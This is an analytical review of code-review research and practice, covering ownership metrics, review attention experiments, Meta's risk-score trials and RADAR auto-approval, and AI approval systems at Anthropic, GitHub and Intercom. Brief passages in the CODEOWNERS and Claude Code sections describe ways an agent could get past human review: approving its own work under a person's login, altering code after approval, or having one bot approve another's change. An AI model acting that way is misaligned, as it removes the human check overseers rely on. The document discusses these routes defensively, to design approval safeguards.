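| Main author of the files | Up 11% to 16% | Down 7% to up 4% | Up 19% to 43% |
| Most active and consistent developers | Up 13% to 23% | Up 16% to 48% | Down 17% to 24% |
| Person with the most, and most recent, review work on the files | Up 8% to 14% | Down 2% to 3% | Down 11% to up 12% |
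| Person with the most to learn | Down 24% to 50% | Down 35% to 50% | Up 49% to 139% |

Assigning reviews to experts need not overload them. Sending changes to people who had recently worked on the same files improved the match between reviewers and changes without adding to the busiest reviewers' work, probably because many of those people were not among the ten busiest. Choosing the project's most established developers did overload reviewers. If the main author always reviews changes to a file, nobody else learns it, and the project may be stuck when that author leaves. Choosing whoever had the most to learn didn't solve that problem, since many of those people soon left the project.

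Kazemi and colleagues then combined two ways of choosing reviewers. If a model predicts that a change is likely to need a later fix, the change goes to the person who knows the files best. For other changes, the second method sometimes picks a reviewer who knows the files less well, to spread knowledge. On average, reviewers' knowledge of the files rose by 12.5% and the number of files that at most one person knew fell by 19.4%, while the busiest reviewers' workload rose by only 0.9%.

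They also report an 80% improvement in safety, but that figure deserves little weight. Changing the reviewer in a simulation can't change which bugs occurred, so they assumed that experts would prevent more of them. Their safety measure multiplies the reviewer's familiarity with the files by the chance that the change is harmless, then sums the results across changes. Suppose one change has a 90% chance of needing a fix and another has a 10% chance. An expert has a familiarity of 2 and a newcomer has 0.5. If the expert reviews the risky change and the newcomer reviews the safe one, the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.65. If they swap, the score is 1.85, so the measure is nearly three times as high for the assignment that the method is meant to avoid.

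The risk predictions were also uneven, with a balanced accuracy of 97.5% for Kubernetes, 75.9% for Roslyn, and 50% for Rust, the same as random guessing. The results for workload and the spread of knowledge are more believable because they depend on who reviewed what, not on which defects an expert would have caught. Live trials of reviewer assignment, such as those at Meta, are a better way to find out whether experts prevent more failures.

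### Turning ownership into a rule

Companies usually put ownership into practice with a list of who must approve changes to which files. GitHub introduced a feature for this in 2017, as Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) explain in *Automated Code Review Assignments*. The list is a text file named CODEOWNERS, and the shop's might contain these lines:

```
*              @shop/engineers
/search/       @shop/search-team
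/payments/     @shop/payments-team
/CODEOWNERS    @shop/lead-engineers
```

Each line gives a path and the people who own it. The asterisk matches every file, but if several lines match a file, GitHub uses the last one. A change to the payment code therefore goes to the payments team, while any engineer can approve a change to the sales report. The last line stops anyone from quietly removing the payments team from the list. By default, GitHub only requests a review from the owners, so the shop also has to turn on a setting that blocks the merge until an owner approves.

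This is a simple way to allocate review by criticality, and anyone can read the rules. But it works by folder, so fixing a typo in the payment code takes up the payments team's time, just as rewriting the refund system does. It also controls only who approves a change, not how carefully they read it.

AI agents have made the details of the approval rule more important. In a guide for software teams, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, warns that requiring a set number of approvals is not enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total. One agent could then write a change and another approve it without any person seeing it. Anthropic advises companies to require an owner's approval, give every path an owner, and make sure the owners are people.

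The guide also recommends that approvals lapse when the author adds new code, since an agent could otherwise alter a change after a person has approved it. Nobody should be able to bypass the rule. Agents should have no access to an owner's login details, because an agent that did could approve its own work under that person's name. These precautions guarantee, at least formally, the kind of independence that the aircraft standards require, but an owner can satisfy them all while approving every change unread.

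### When AI writes most of the code

The ownership studies assumed that people understand the code they write. Greiler and colleagues counted changes instead of lines because, in their view, an engineer has to know a file to make even a small change to it. That was a reasonable assumption in 2015, but an engineer can now ask an agent to change a file they have never opened.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says that Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, although riskier changes may need more approval. Under the team's rule, "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a change is responsible for it, whether or not they wrote it.

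The usual ownership measures make little sense for such a product. If the records list Claude as the author, a typical file looks strongly owned because Claude made 90% of the changes, though perhaps no person understands it. If they list whoever merged each change, they show who is responsible, but that person may have read very little of the code. An engineer who merges work that Claude both wrote and reviewed may be recorded as the file's main author but know as little about it as Eve does.

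InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The claim is not very radical, because surely nobody ever had a complete mental model of Windows either. In a large system, it matters more that somebody understands each part well enough to notice a bad change to it or repair it in an emergency.

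In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, an anonymous commentator, claudenews (2026), objects that a team can manage without a complete mental model most of the time and still need one. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the commentator adds, the team needs a good way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong. The objection is persuasive because if Claude misunderstood a requirement when writing the code, it could easily repeat the mistake when explaining the code, much as human designers of supposedly independent systems tend to make the same mistakes.

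In *More Code, More Chaos*, Sev (2026), an engineering manager whose team had used AI tools for about seven months, complains that engineers constantly switch between projects and have to review changes without knowing the background. Sev had found no solution to most of these problems. Responsibility can become confused at Anthropic as well. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes an employee there who had not yet fixed a problem when a colleague's Claude fixed it. The employee found out only because another Claude detected that the change had already landed.

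The Claude Code team reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but developers usually revert a change soon after a problem appears. If the team is losing its understanding of the code, the damage might show up much later, for instance when Claude can't diagnose a serious failure and no engineer knows that part of the system well enough to take over.

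Anthropic still wants specialists to review some code, and *Running an AI-native engineering org* gives examples that include security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system handles untrusted data or requests. Those specialists will have to learn the code even if they write little of it. The results from Qt and OpenStack suggest that regular reviewing could be enough, but a team that tries to minimise human review time gives its engineers fewer chances to learn that way.

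## Do human reviewers look harder where they are told to?

A risk score or an approval rule can prevent failures only if it makes people read the risky code more carefully. Reviewers already spread their attention unevenly, partly for reasons unrelated to risk.

### The first file gets the most attention

GitHub and other popular review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. If a developer at the online shop edits both the sales report and the refund code, the reviewer sees `analytics/report` before `payments/refund`, although a mistake in the refund code would cost far more.

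*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files listed near the top of a pull request received more comments than files near the bottom. The difference remained after controlling for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters, and the tendency of test files to come last and attract few comments.

Comments are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a file closely without commenting on it. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug. One bug denied a 10% discount to customers at membership level 2, and the other charged British customers twice the correct shipping price. The researchers randomized which of these two files each participant saw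 first.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping price | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position clearly mattered for the discount bug, while the difference for the shipping bug could easily be due to chance. The paper reports 64% lower odds of finding the discount bug, which means the probability of finding it fell by about two fifths.

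Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Reviewers seem to worry more about file order in general than about its effect on their own reviews. More than 63% of the reviewers surveyed in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) were unsure or concerned about missing bugs because of file order.

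A review tool could list the riskiest file first with little extra work once a company has scores for its files. Some reviewers already choose their own order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for signs of this in GitHub reviews, such as starting with the largest edit. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) cite evidence that 44.6% of reviewers depart from alphabetical order.

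Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a file's position predicts later bugs. They used 330,343 pull requests with at least two files, and counted a bug as missed if the next pull request to change the file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% in thirtieth. The trend is very weak, and the measure is crude, since it implies that reviewers missed something in more than half of all files. The experiment is better evidence that position affects what people find, but a team that reorders its files shouldn't expect a large drop in bugs.

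### Larger changes get less attention per file

In the same data, each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. The effect compounds, so a file in a twelve-file change has about 40% of the odds of a file in a two-file change. Reviewers seem to have a limited amount of attention for each change, whatever its size.

Files in very small and very large changes were more likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards than files in medium-sized ones. More than 60% of files in changes of two or three files soon needed a fix, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and 59% in those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. It may also be that many small changes are hasty repairs to troublesome files, which soon need another repair. Rahman and colleagues advise against treating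 ten files as a target, and a team would gain nothing by adding unnecessary files to its small changes.

Comments were also a poor sign that a file was safe, since files that soon needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received one. Reviewers may have noticed that those files were difficult without finding what was wrong with them. A manager who counts comments to judge how well people review risky code could therefore overrate the reviews.

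### Asking reviewers to think about security

Telling people what kind of problem to look for can have a much larger effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, 62% of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

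One group received no special instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
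| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Averaged over both flaws, the instruction raised the chance of finding a vulnerability from 12% to 54%, a remarkable increase for a few sentences of text. People were therefore about four and a half times as likely to find one, not eight times as Braz and colleagues write, because eight is a ratio of odds.

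Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though the short one covered exactly the problems in the code. Many participants lacked the knowledge to use it. One noticed MD5 but thought it was a good choice. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews but may worsen performance in simpler ones. The participants' review was fairly simple, so a checklist might still help with a change spread over thirty files.

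The instruction would probably have less effect in daily work. The participants read it once, just before they reviewed code that contained vulnerabilities. Someone who sees the same sentence on every change may soon stop noticing it. The shop would do better to show it only on changes to security-sensitive code.

### Showing reviewers which changes are risky

A risk label is less specific than a security instruction because it warns reviewers that something may be wrong without identifying the kind of problem to look for. Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested such labels with a prototype called Gherald in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (2024). Gherald rates a change by its author's experience and how often the files and methods in it have had bugs, and shows how the change compares with other recent ones.

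The researchers took seven old changes to Apache Commons Lang, a Java utility library. Five had later needed bug fixes, and the other two had no known faults. Each participant received three changes, two of them faulty, ranked them by risk, then reviewed them for bugs. Of the 48 participants in the final analysis, 26 had Gherald and 22 did not.

Participants with Gherald ranked the changes better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a fully reversed one, they averaged 0.77, compared with 0.53 for those without it. Random guessing would average 0.5, so participants without the tool did little better than chance at identifying which changes were worst. Those with Gherald also found an average of 30% of the known bugs, compared with 12% for the others. Thirteen of the 26 participants with the tool found at least one bug, compared with five of the 22 without it.

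These results are encouraging but fragile. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants. They also used one-tailed tests, which consider only the possibility that the tool helps. If Gherald made no difference to the bugs people found, there would be a 3% chance of an improvement this large. A two-tailed test would double that to about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Participants with Gherald also found bugs faster, but that difference very narrowly missed the 5% threshold even with a one-tailed test.

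The setting also favoured the tool, because there was nearly always something for a careful reviewer to find. At work, most changes are harmless and reviewers are in a hurry. That may be one reason Lewis and colleagues saw no change in behaviour when Google flagged files that often had bugs.

### Meta's first trial: an extra reviewer

Paraspatki and colleagues tested a stronger intervention on real work at Meta, in a five-week trial of 15,794 changes that the company's Diff Risk Score had placed in the riskiest 5%. They randomly assigned about half to ordinary review. For the others, Meta's software added an extra reviewer, usually someone who had recently worked on the same files or with the author. If the author tried to merge one of these changes without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, the software showed a warning. The author could bypass it by giving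 a reason, such as an urgent repair.

| Outcome | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9% |
| All comments | +6.2% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.6% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
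| Time from submission to merging | +0.45% |

The percentages are relative, so they may make the effect sound larger than it is. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the 9.56% as "about a 10% relative increase" but do not give the starting figure. If 30% of changes fell below the threshold under ordinary review, the new procedure raised that to about 33%.

The 0.45% is the increase in the time from submission to merging, including time when nobody was looking at the change, although the paper's summary calls it reviewing time. Active reading time rose by 0.97%. Even that is surprisingly little, since an extra person who read the whole change carefully should add far more than 1%. Perhaps many of the extra reviewers only glanced at the code, or the other reviewers read less because they knew an expert would also review it.

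Authors may therefore be largely responsible for the lower scores. Paraspatki and colleagues explain that authors often reworked a flagged change until its score fell below the threshold, so it no longer needed the extra approval. Some of that work must have made the code safer. But the score also depends on the change's title and testing plan, so an author could perhaps lower it by describing the same code differently. Splitting a risky change into smaller ones might also lower each score without reducing the total risk.

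The rise in abandoned changes is similarly hard to interpret. Abandoning a change prevents harm if the idea was dangerous, but not if the author gave up on a useful feature or submitted it again in another form. Reviewers did not formally reject significantly more changes, so authors seem to have decided for themselves to abandon their changes after reading the comments or the warning.

All of these outcomes are scores or activity. The trial did not measure whether the number of changes causing production incidents fell, and it was too small to do so reliably. In Meta's 2023 test of the score, there were about 80 incidents among the riskiest 5% of changes (some 9,050), a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, and a fall would have had to be around 40% to be likely to reach statistical significance. To detect a fall of 10%, Meta would need about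 170,000 risky changes in each group, which would take roughly two years at the pace of this trial. Meta already keeps the incident records it would need.

### Meta's second trial: a better choice of reviewer

Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often lacked the right background. Meta had designed its original recommender to speed up reviews by predicting who would respond in any way to a change. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new one that gives most weight to how long a candidate has spent reading the author's earlier changes and to the candidate's experience with the files.

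The second trial lasted two weeks and covered 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Every change went through the new procedure, and the only difference was which recommender chose the extra reviewer. In relative terms, the recommended reviewer made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes with the new recommender, and reviewers' active reading time rose by 10.8%.

The extra reading is a good sign, but more acceptances are not necessarily an improvement, because lenient reviewers accept more changes. The total number of comments on each change did not rise significantly, so the new reviewers may have made comments that someone else would otherwise have made. The number of final versions that fell below the high-risk threshold did not differ significantly either.

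Paraspatki and colleagues write that they still saw a similar drop in the final risk score from adding reviewers. The second trial cannot establish that, because it had no group without an extra reviewer. Meta's decision to adopt the new recommender for the riskiest 5% of changes was still reasonable, because the recommended reviewers did more work and changes were not significantly delayed. But neither trial shows whether experts prevent more failures than other reviewers do, and that gap was also the main weakness of the simulation by Kazemi and colleagues.

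### When most warnings are false alarms

Alarm fatigue sets in when people see so many false warnings that they stop responding to them. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which developers ignored 35% to 91% of static analysis warnings. They also cite earlier work that set a 10% limit on false alarms for code review tools. They tested a leading model for predicting risky changes on two projects, and at best about half of its warnings were correct.

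Meta's score is very far from that limit, since about 99 of every 100 warnings are false alarms. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a static analysis warning points to a specific fault and a risk score does not. But a reviewer who carefully reads a hundred flagged changes and finds nothing serious in nearly all of them may well read the next hundred faster.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) gives other reasons why developers reject warnings. The tool may not fit into their normal work, the warning may give them nothing to act on, or the bug may be possible in theory but never happen in practice. Meta's procedure handles the first two fairly well, because the warning appears in the ordinary review tool and gives the author a way to clear it, such as adding a switch that can quickly turn the new code off. The third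 is harder to avoid when nearly all flagged changes turn out to be harmless.

Few authors bypassed the warning during Meta's first trial, but five weeks is a short time for fatigue to develop. If it does develop, flagging more changes could easily be self-defeating. Suppose reviewers take 80% of warnings seriously when Meta flags 5% of changes, but only 50% when it flags 10%. If the score works as well as in the 2023 test, about 21% of the incident-causing changes would get a careful reading either way, but flagging 10% would produce twice as many warnings. A company should track how often people act on its warnings and be prepared to raise the threshold if they start to ignore them.

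### Does the attention come from somewhere else?

Unless reviewers work longer hours, extra time they spend on flagged code leaves less for everything else. The company wants this shift if the time prevents more harm on flagged code than it would elsewhere. The shift is a problem if reviewers stop searching other code merely because a flag pointed them to one spot.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They asked 29 developers to review small programs with problems they had inserted, such as logic errors and duplicated code. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the problems on average. These final reviews typically included half of the problems, no more than reviews written from scratch. If the developers starting from ChatGPT's review had searched as thoroughly as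 the others and added their findings to it, they should have reached roughly 70%, or somewhat less if they and ChatGPT tended to find the same easy problems.

Across all their reviews, developers without help commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The ChatGPT group reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Today's models find far more problems than the one in this experiment, so a reviewer who looks only where the AI has commented will miss less. But people have more reason to trust a better model, and may search even less for the problems it misses.

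Fregnan and colleagues describe a more reassuring result from an experiment by Spadini and colleagues. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, reviewers who saw an existing comment about one type of bug did not overlook other types, and the comment reminded them to check for something they usually ignored. One hint may leave reviewers feeling that they still have to search, whereas a long list of problems looks like a finished review. A risk label on a whole change is probably closer to a hint, because the reviewer still has to find the fault.

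The experiments on steering attention provide little evidence on whether reviewers become less careful elsewhere. Braz and colleagues had removed other faults from their code, so their experiment could not show whether reviewers focusing on security miss more ordinary bugs. Meta's trials covered only high-risk changes, and the paper has no figures on how carefully people reviewed the rest.

The same people could also review changes in both halves of Meta's trials. The first trial overstated the benefit of an extra reviewer if they took time away from the comparison group's changes, and understated it if they carried more careful habits over to that group. Meta could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning whole teams to the new procedure, then comparing reading time and incidents across all their changes, including the ones it never flagged.

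## How do companies decide which changes need no human reviewer?

Meta also uses its risk score to find changes that are safe enough to merge without a human reading them. Its system for this, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), reviewed 25,000 changes a day at its peak, according to Adams and colleagues. Anthropic, Intercom and others also let AI approve some changes in 2026. All these companies keep some code for human reviewers, but they choose it in different ways.

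### How a change passes through RADAR

When an engineer at Meta rewords an error message, RADAR first checks the author. The author must either have a suitable job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author also needs an on-call rotation, so somebody is responsible if the code fails.

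RADAR then checks whether a change touches code that always needs a human reviewer. Such code is open source, falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or already requires additional reviews. Certain phrases and file names also disqualify a change from skipping human review, and its automated tests must be in an acceptable state.

If the change to the error message reaches this stage, its Diff Risk Score must place it among the safest 5% of changes, unless that part of Meta has chosen a different threshold. An AI reviewer also reads the edited lines and sorts the edits into categories. Safe categories include formatting, comments, extra logging, new tests and the removal of unused code. The change passes only if every edit is in a safe category and the AI reviewer rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change with any sign of risk, such as a logic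 error or a security flaw, goes to a human reviewer.

The author may then merge the change immediately, and a colleague will review it afterwards. RADAR applies stricter criteria to decide whether to drop the later review too. Authors can still choose to wait for a human reviewer before merging.

The confidence rating is probably a rough filter, since Meta's engineers expected numbers of this kind to be too inconsistent for the risk score.

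### Changes that software writes

RADAR has separate rules for changes that software writes. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same sort of edit in many files. If a codemod makes every edit by fixed rules, as when it renames a function throughout the system, engineers approve the codemod once, and its changes then need neither a risk score nor an AI review. If a language model writes the edits, they can vary, so RADAR checks each change separately.

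Other changes come from RACER, an AI agent that does routine maintenance. It follows runbooks, each containing written instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, 59% of them without any human revision.

At Meta, a runbook needs a good record before its changes can skip human review. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of changes. Each change must also be among the safest 50% by risk score if the runbook is on an approved list, or the safest 20% if it isn't. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also bars any with words such as "test" in their names, so that people still check changes to the testing system.

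An approved change waits for a set time before it lands, and a person can reject it during the delay. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which restricts the damage if the runbook starts making bad edits.

Sixty days without an incident is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. In Meta's 2023 data, about one change in 600 caused an incident. A runbook with the lowest daily limit can land at most 600 unread changes in 60 days. By a common rule of thumb, no incidents in 600 changes is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 600, or three times the 2023 average. The runbook would need about 1,800 changes without an incident to show it was no worse than average. Reverts and rejections are more useful at first because they are more common and so reveal a bad runbook sooner.

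Each part of Meta can choose its own thresholds. One part has relaxed the risk threshold for software-written changes until it has almost no effect, and relies on the AI reviewer instead. About 26% of changes now pass the verification step for human authors, far more than one would expect from a 5% threshold, so other parts of Meta have probably relaxed theirs too.

### What Meta's safety figures show

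By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

But RADAR's changes would cause fewer incidents than others even if people still read every one, because RADAR selects low-risk changes. In the 2023 test of the risk score, when people normally reviewed changes before merging, the half of changes rated safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and changes the AI reviewer flags as risky, so selection could plausibly account for the whole ratio of one fiftieth.

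Meta could have reported the same ratio even if removing human review had done harm. Suppose that other changes cause one incident per 600, and that the changes RADAR selects would cause one per 60,000, a hundredth of that rate, if people reviewed them. If removing review doubled the incident rate among the selected changes, they would cause one per 30,000. That is a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, which is the ratio Meta reported.

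Removing the review might still be the right decision, because most companies could easily find a better use for the time. On those assumptions, the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed would cause about eleven incidents without review, instead of five or six with it. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 55,000 hours, or roughly 10,000 hours for each incident prevented.

Meta's experts examined every incident linked to RADAR and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This suggests that human review would have made little difference, and it is more informative than the ratios because it directly concerns the effect of review. But the experts worked for the company that built the system, and they probably had fewer than twenty incidents to judge, assuming other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate.

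The ratios also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not land. Some of those may never have landed at all, and a change that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of them landed, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, the incident ratio for landed changes would be about 1 in 31 instead of 1 in 50, and the revert ratio would be slightly more than a half instead of a third.

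Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the ratios are not causal estimates. They are less careful when they conclude that relaxing the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% increased the number of automatic approvals without making the system less safe. They report the current approval rate, 60.31%, but not the earlier one, so readers can't tell how much it rose or whether the new threshold was responsible.

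The evidence that safety held steady is no better, because the incident ratio combines changes from before and after the threshold moved. Suppose the changes that were always eligible cause incidents at 1/100 the rate of other changes, and the newly eligible ones at 1/10. If the newly eligible changes make up 1/9 of the total, the combined ratio is 1/50, even though they cause incidents at ten times the rate of the changes that were always eligible. Meta could settle this by publishing separate figures for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles. For now, the record shows only that relaxing the threshold did not cause enough incidents to make the overall ratio look bad.

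The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be right as written, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. It probably means that human-reviewed changes take over 330% longer. If a RADAR change takes ten hours, a human-reviewed one would take at least 43, and the reduction would be about 77%. The time that changes spend in review or waiting for it fell by 35%. Both figures also depend on which changes RADAR handles, since a reworded error message usually gets through review faster than a new payment system.

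### How the Claude Code team decides

Anthropic's Claude Code team also lets some changes merge without human approval. The team aims to reduce the time people spend on review without causing more reverts or incidents. Wang describes the process as a series of checks, each of which catches some problems and misses others.

1. Before submitting a change, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second AI agent, which has not seen the first one's work in progress, then reviews the edits.
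2. After submission, the automated tests run on several operating systems. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each suspected bug is real. A separate security review follows. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
3. A classifier, an AI model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs no human approval, one or two. Changes to certain files always need a person.
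4. The tests run again on the latest version of the shared code with the change added. Anthropic's employees then use the new version before customers do, and the team releases it gradually. The team can switch off a faulty feature or restore the old version quickly.

Even a change in the middle tier may not be reviewed by a second person, since the one person involved can be its author. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, reported in July 2026 that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and relied more on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), an AI agent's approval never counts as a person's, and the files that always need a person include those for billing, for the program that installs updates on users' computers, and for the automated tests.

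Requiring human review for changes to the updater and the automated tests is sensible. If the team breaks an ordinary feature, it can send users a corrected version, but a broken updater might prevent the correction from reaching them. Anyone who could change the tests without review could also weaken the checks on every later change.

The team measures how much human time the process uses by counting the human approvals and comments on each change and tracking how long changes wait for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in them would mean the work has only moved from reviewing code to repairing it.

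A guardrail of this kind can miss moderate increases in incidents. A team that averages four incidents a month will have six or more in about one month in five by chance alone. Six incidents in the month after a reduction in human review could therefore reflect chance or a real increase of 50%, and the team would learn little from that month about which it was. It would need many months of data, and by then its code and AI models would probably have changed.

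The team's figures for June to September 2026 have a similar weakness. Merged changes more than doubled, and the share that were reverted fell by over 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The share may have fallen because of better AI review, but Claude may also have become better at writing code, or the team may have merged more small, simple changes. No comparable team kept full human review over the same months, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the new process. They are still evidence against the fear that reducing human review would quickly cause a wave of reverts.

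The developer paddo objects that the AI reviewers' votes are not independent, because Claude does all the AI reviewing. Extra checks add little if they all miss the same faults, as with a car's controller and monitor.

To support the objection, paddo gives figures from 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. However, the serious bugs came from only about ten different changes, and developers had edited some of the code between the two reviews. The figures also don't cover the tests and gradual releases in Anthropic's process, which could catch faults that every copy of Claude misses.

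### Claude Approvals

In 2026, AI companies moved quickly from offering tools that review changes to offering tools that approve them. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By September, GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer could approve changes, and its approvals could count towards the number required. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

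Anthropic followed in November with Claude Approvals, which applies a policy that the customer writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) compares it to a smarter version of GitHub's CODEOWNERS file. The online shop's policy might look like this:

```
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Payment code takes two people."
    paths: ["payments/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
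    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "All other code takes one person."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

Each rule names files and how many people, or seats, a change to them needs. "Comments" means Claude can comment on a change but not approve it. A change to the payment code matches both rules, and the stricter one applies, so it needs two people. In a CODEOWNERS file, by contrast, a carelessly placed line can cancel a stricter one above it.

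Rules can also depend on facts about a change, such as its length or author, or on a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. For example, the shop could let Claude approve short changes to the sales report that a classifier rates as harmless. Claude Approvals always uses the policy in the main version of the code, so a change can't loosen the rules for its own approval. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that Anthropic's command for submitting changes automatically also won't commit edits to the folder that holds the policy, so someone has to commit those by hand.

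It is easy to write a policy that requires less review than its author intended. The list of risks in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the product's documentation, includes these:

- The author of a change can fill one of the seats. Under the shop's second rule, an engineer can therefore merge a change to the sales report that nobody else has seen.
- A policy that lets Claude approve a change does not by itself start an AI review. Unless the company also requires a review, Claude can approve code that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed.
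- The policy blocks nothing unless an administrator makes the check compulsory on GitHub.

A team can first run the policy in observe mode, as the shop's file specifies. Claude Approvals then shows what it would have decided but doesn't enforce it, which is a good way to find mistakes in the rules. If the shop saw that 200 changes a month would merge without a second person reviewing them, it could read a few dozen of those changes before enforcing the policy.

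In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, ryanvale (2026) warns that even observe mode can change how much review code gets. If a policy covers all the files in a change, automatic AI reviews usually stop unless the matching rule enables them. The "advisory" lines in the shop's policy are there to keep those reviews running. In observe mode the check normally ends with a neutral result, which GitHub treats as a pass, so a team that only glanced at the passed checks might not notice that it had lost its AI reviews.

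### Intercom and Rewind

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets AI approve more than 19% of the changes to its two main codebases with no human reviewer. The company's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewer made up of several AI agents. One checks whether the description of a change is clear, another checks whether the code matches the description, and others look for faulty logic or safety problems. In a test on old changes, the system objected to a one-line edit to on-screen text because the new text contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code. The engineers had at first thought the objection was a mistake.

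Intercom first piloted AI approval on just over 100 changes and had to revert none of them. The pilot was too small to show much, because Intercom reverts only about 0.5% of the AI-written changes to its backend, the part that runs on its servers. At that rate, a group that size would have no reverts about 59% of the time. In the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom released 497 changes that AI had both written and approved.

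Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend changes, the figures were 0.22% and 2%. People approved most of the AI-written code, although Intercom treats these figures as evidence for its automatic approvals. Fin, Intercom's AI business, calls a change agent-driven when an engineer describes the problem and the agent writes all the code. Over 93% of changes are agent-driven, and AI approved about 19% of all changes, so human reviewers must have approved at least three quarters of the agent-driven ones. The few changes that engineers write themselves may also be unusually difficult, which would raise their revert rate.

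Intercom also argues that a human approved every change that caused an outage in the past. One would expect this if people approved every change, so it doesn't show that human approval is worse than AI approval. But it is a fair argument against the idea that human review guarantees safety.

Intercom's AI does not approve changes that are too large, complex or broad, which gives engineers a reason to submit smaller ones that are easier to test and undo. The average change has still grown slightly, according to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, but Fin expects this incentive to make changes smaller.

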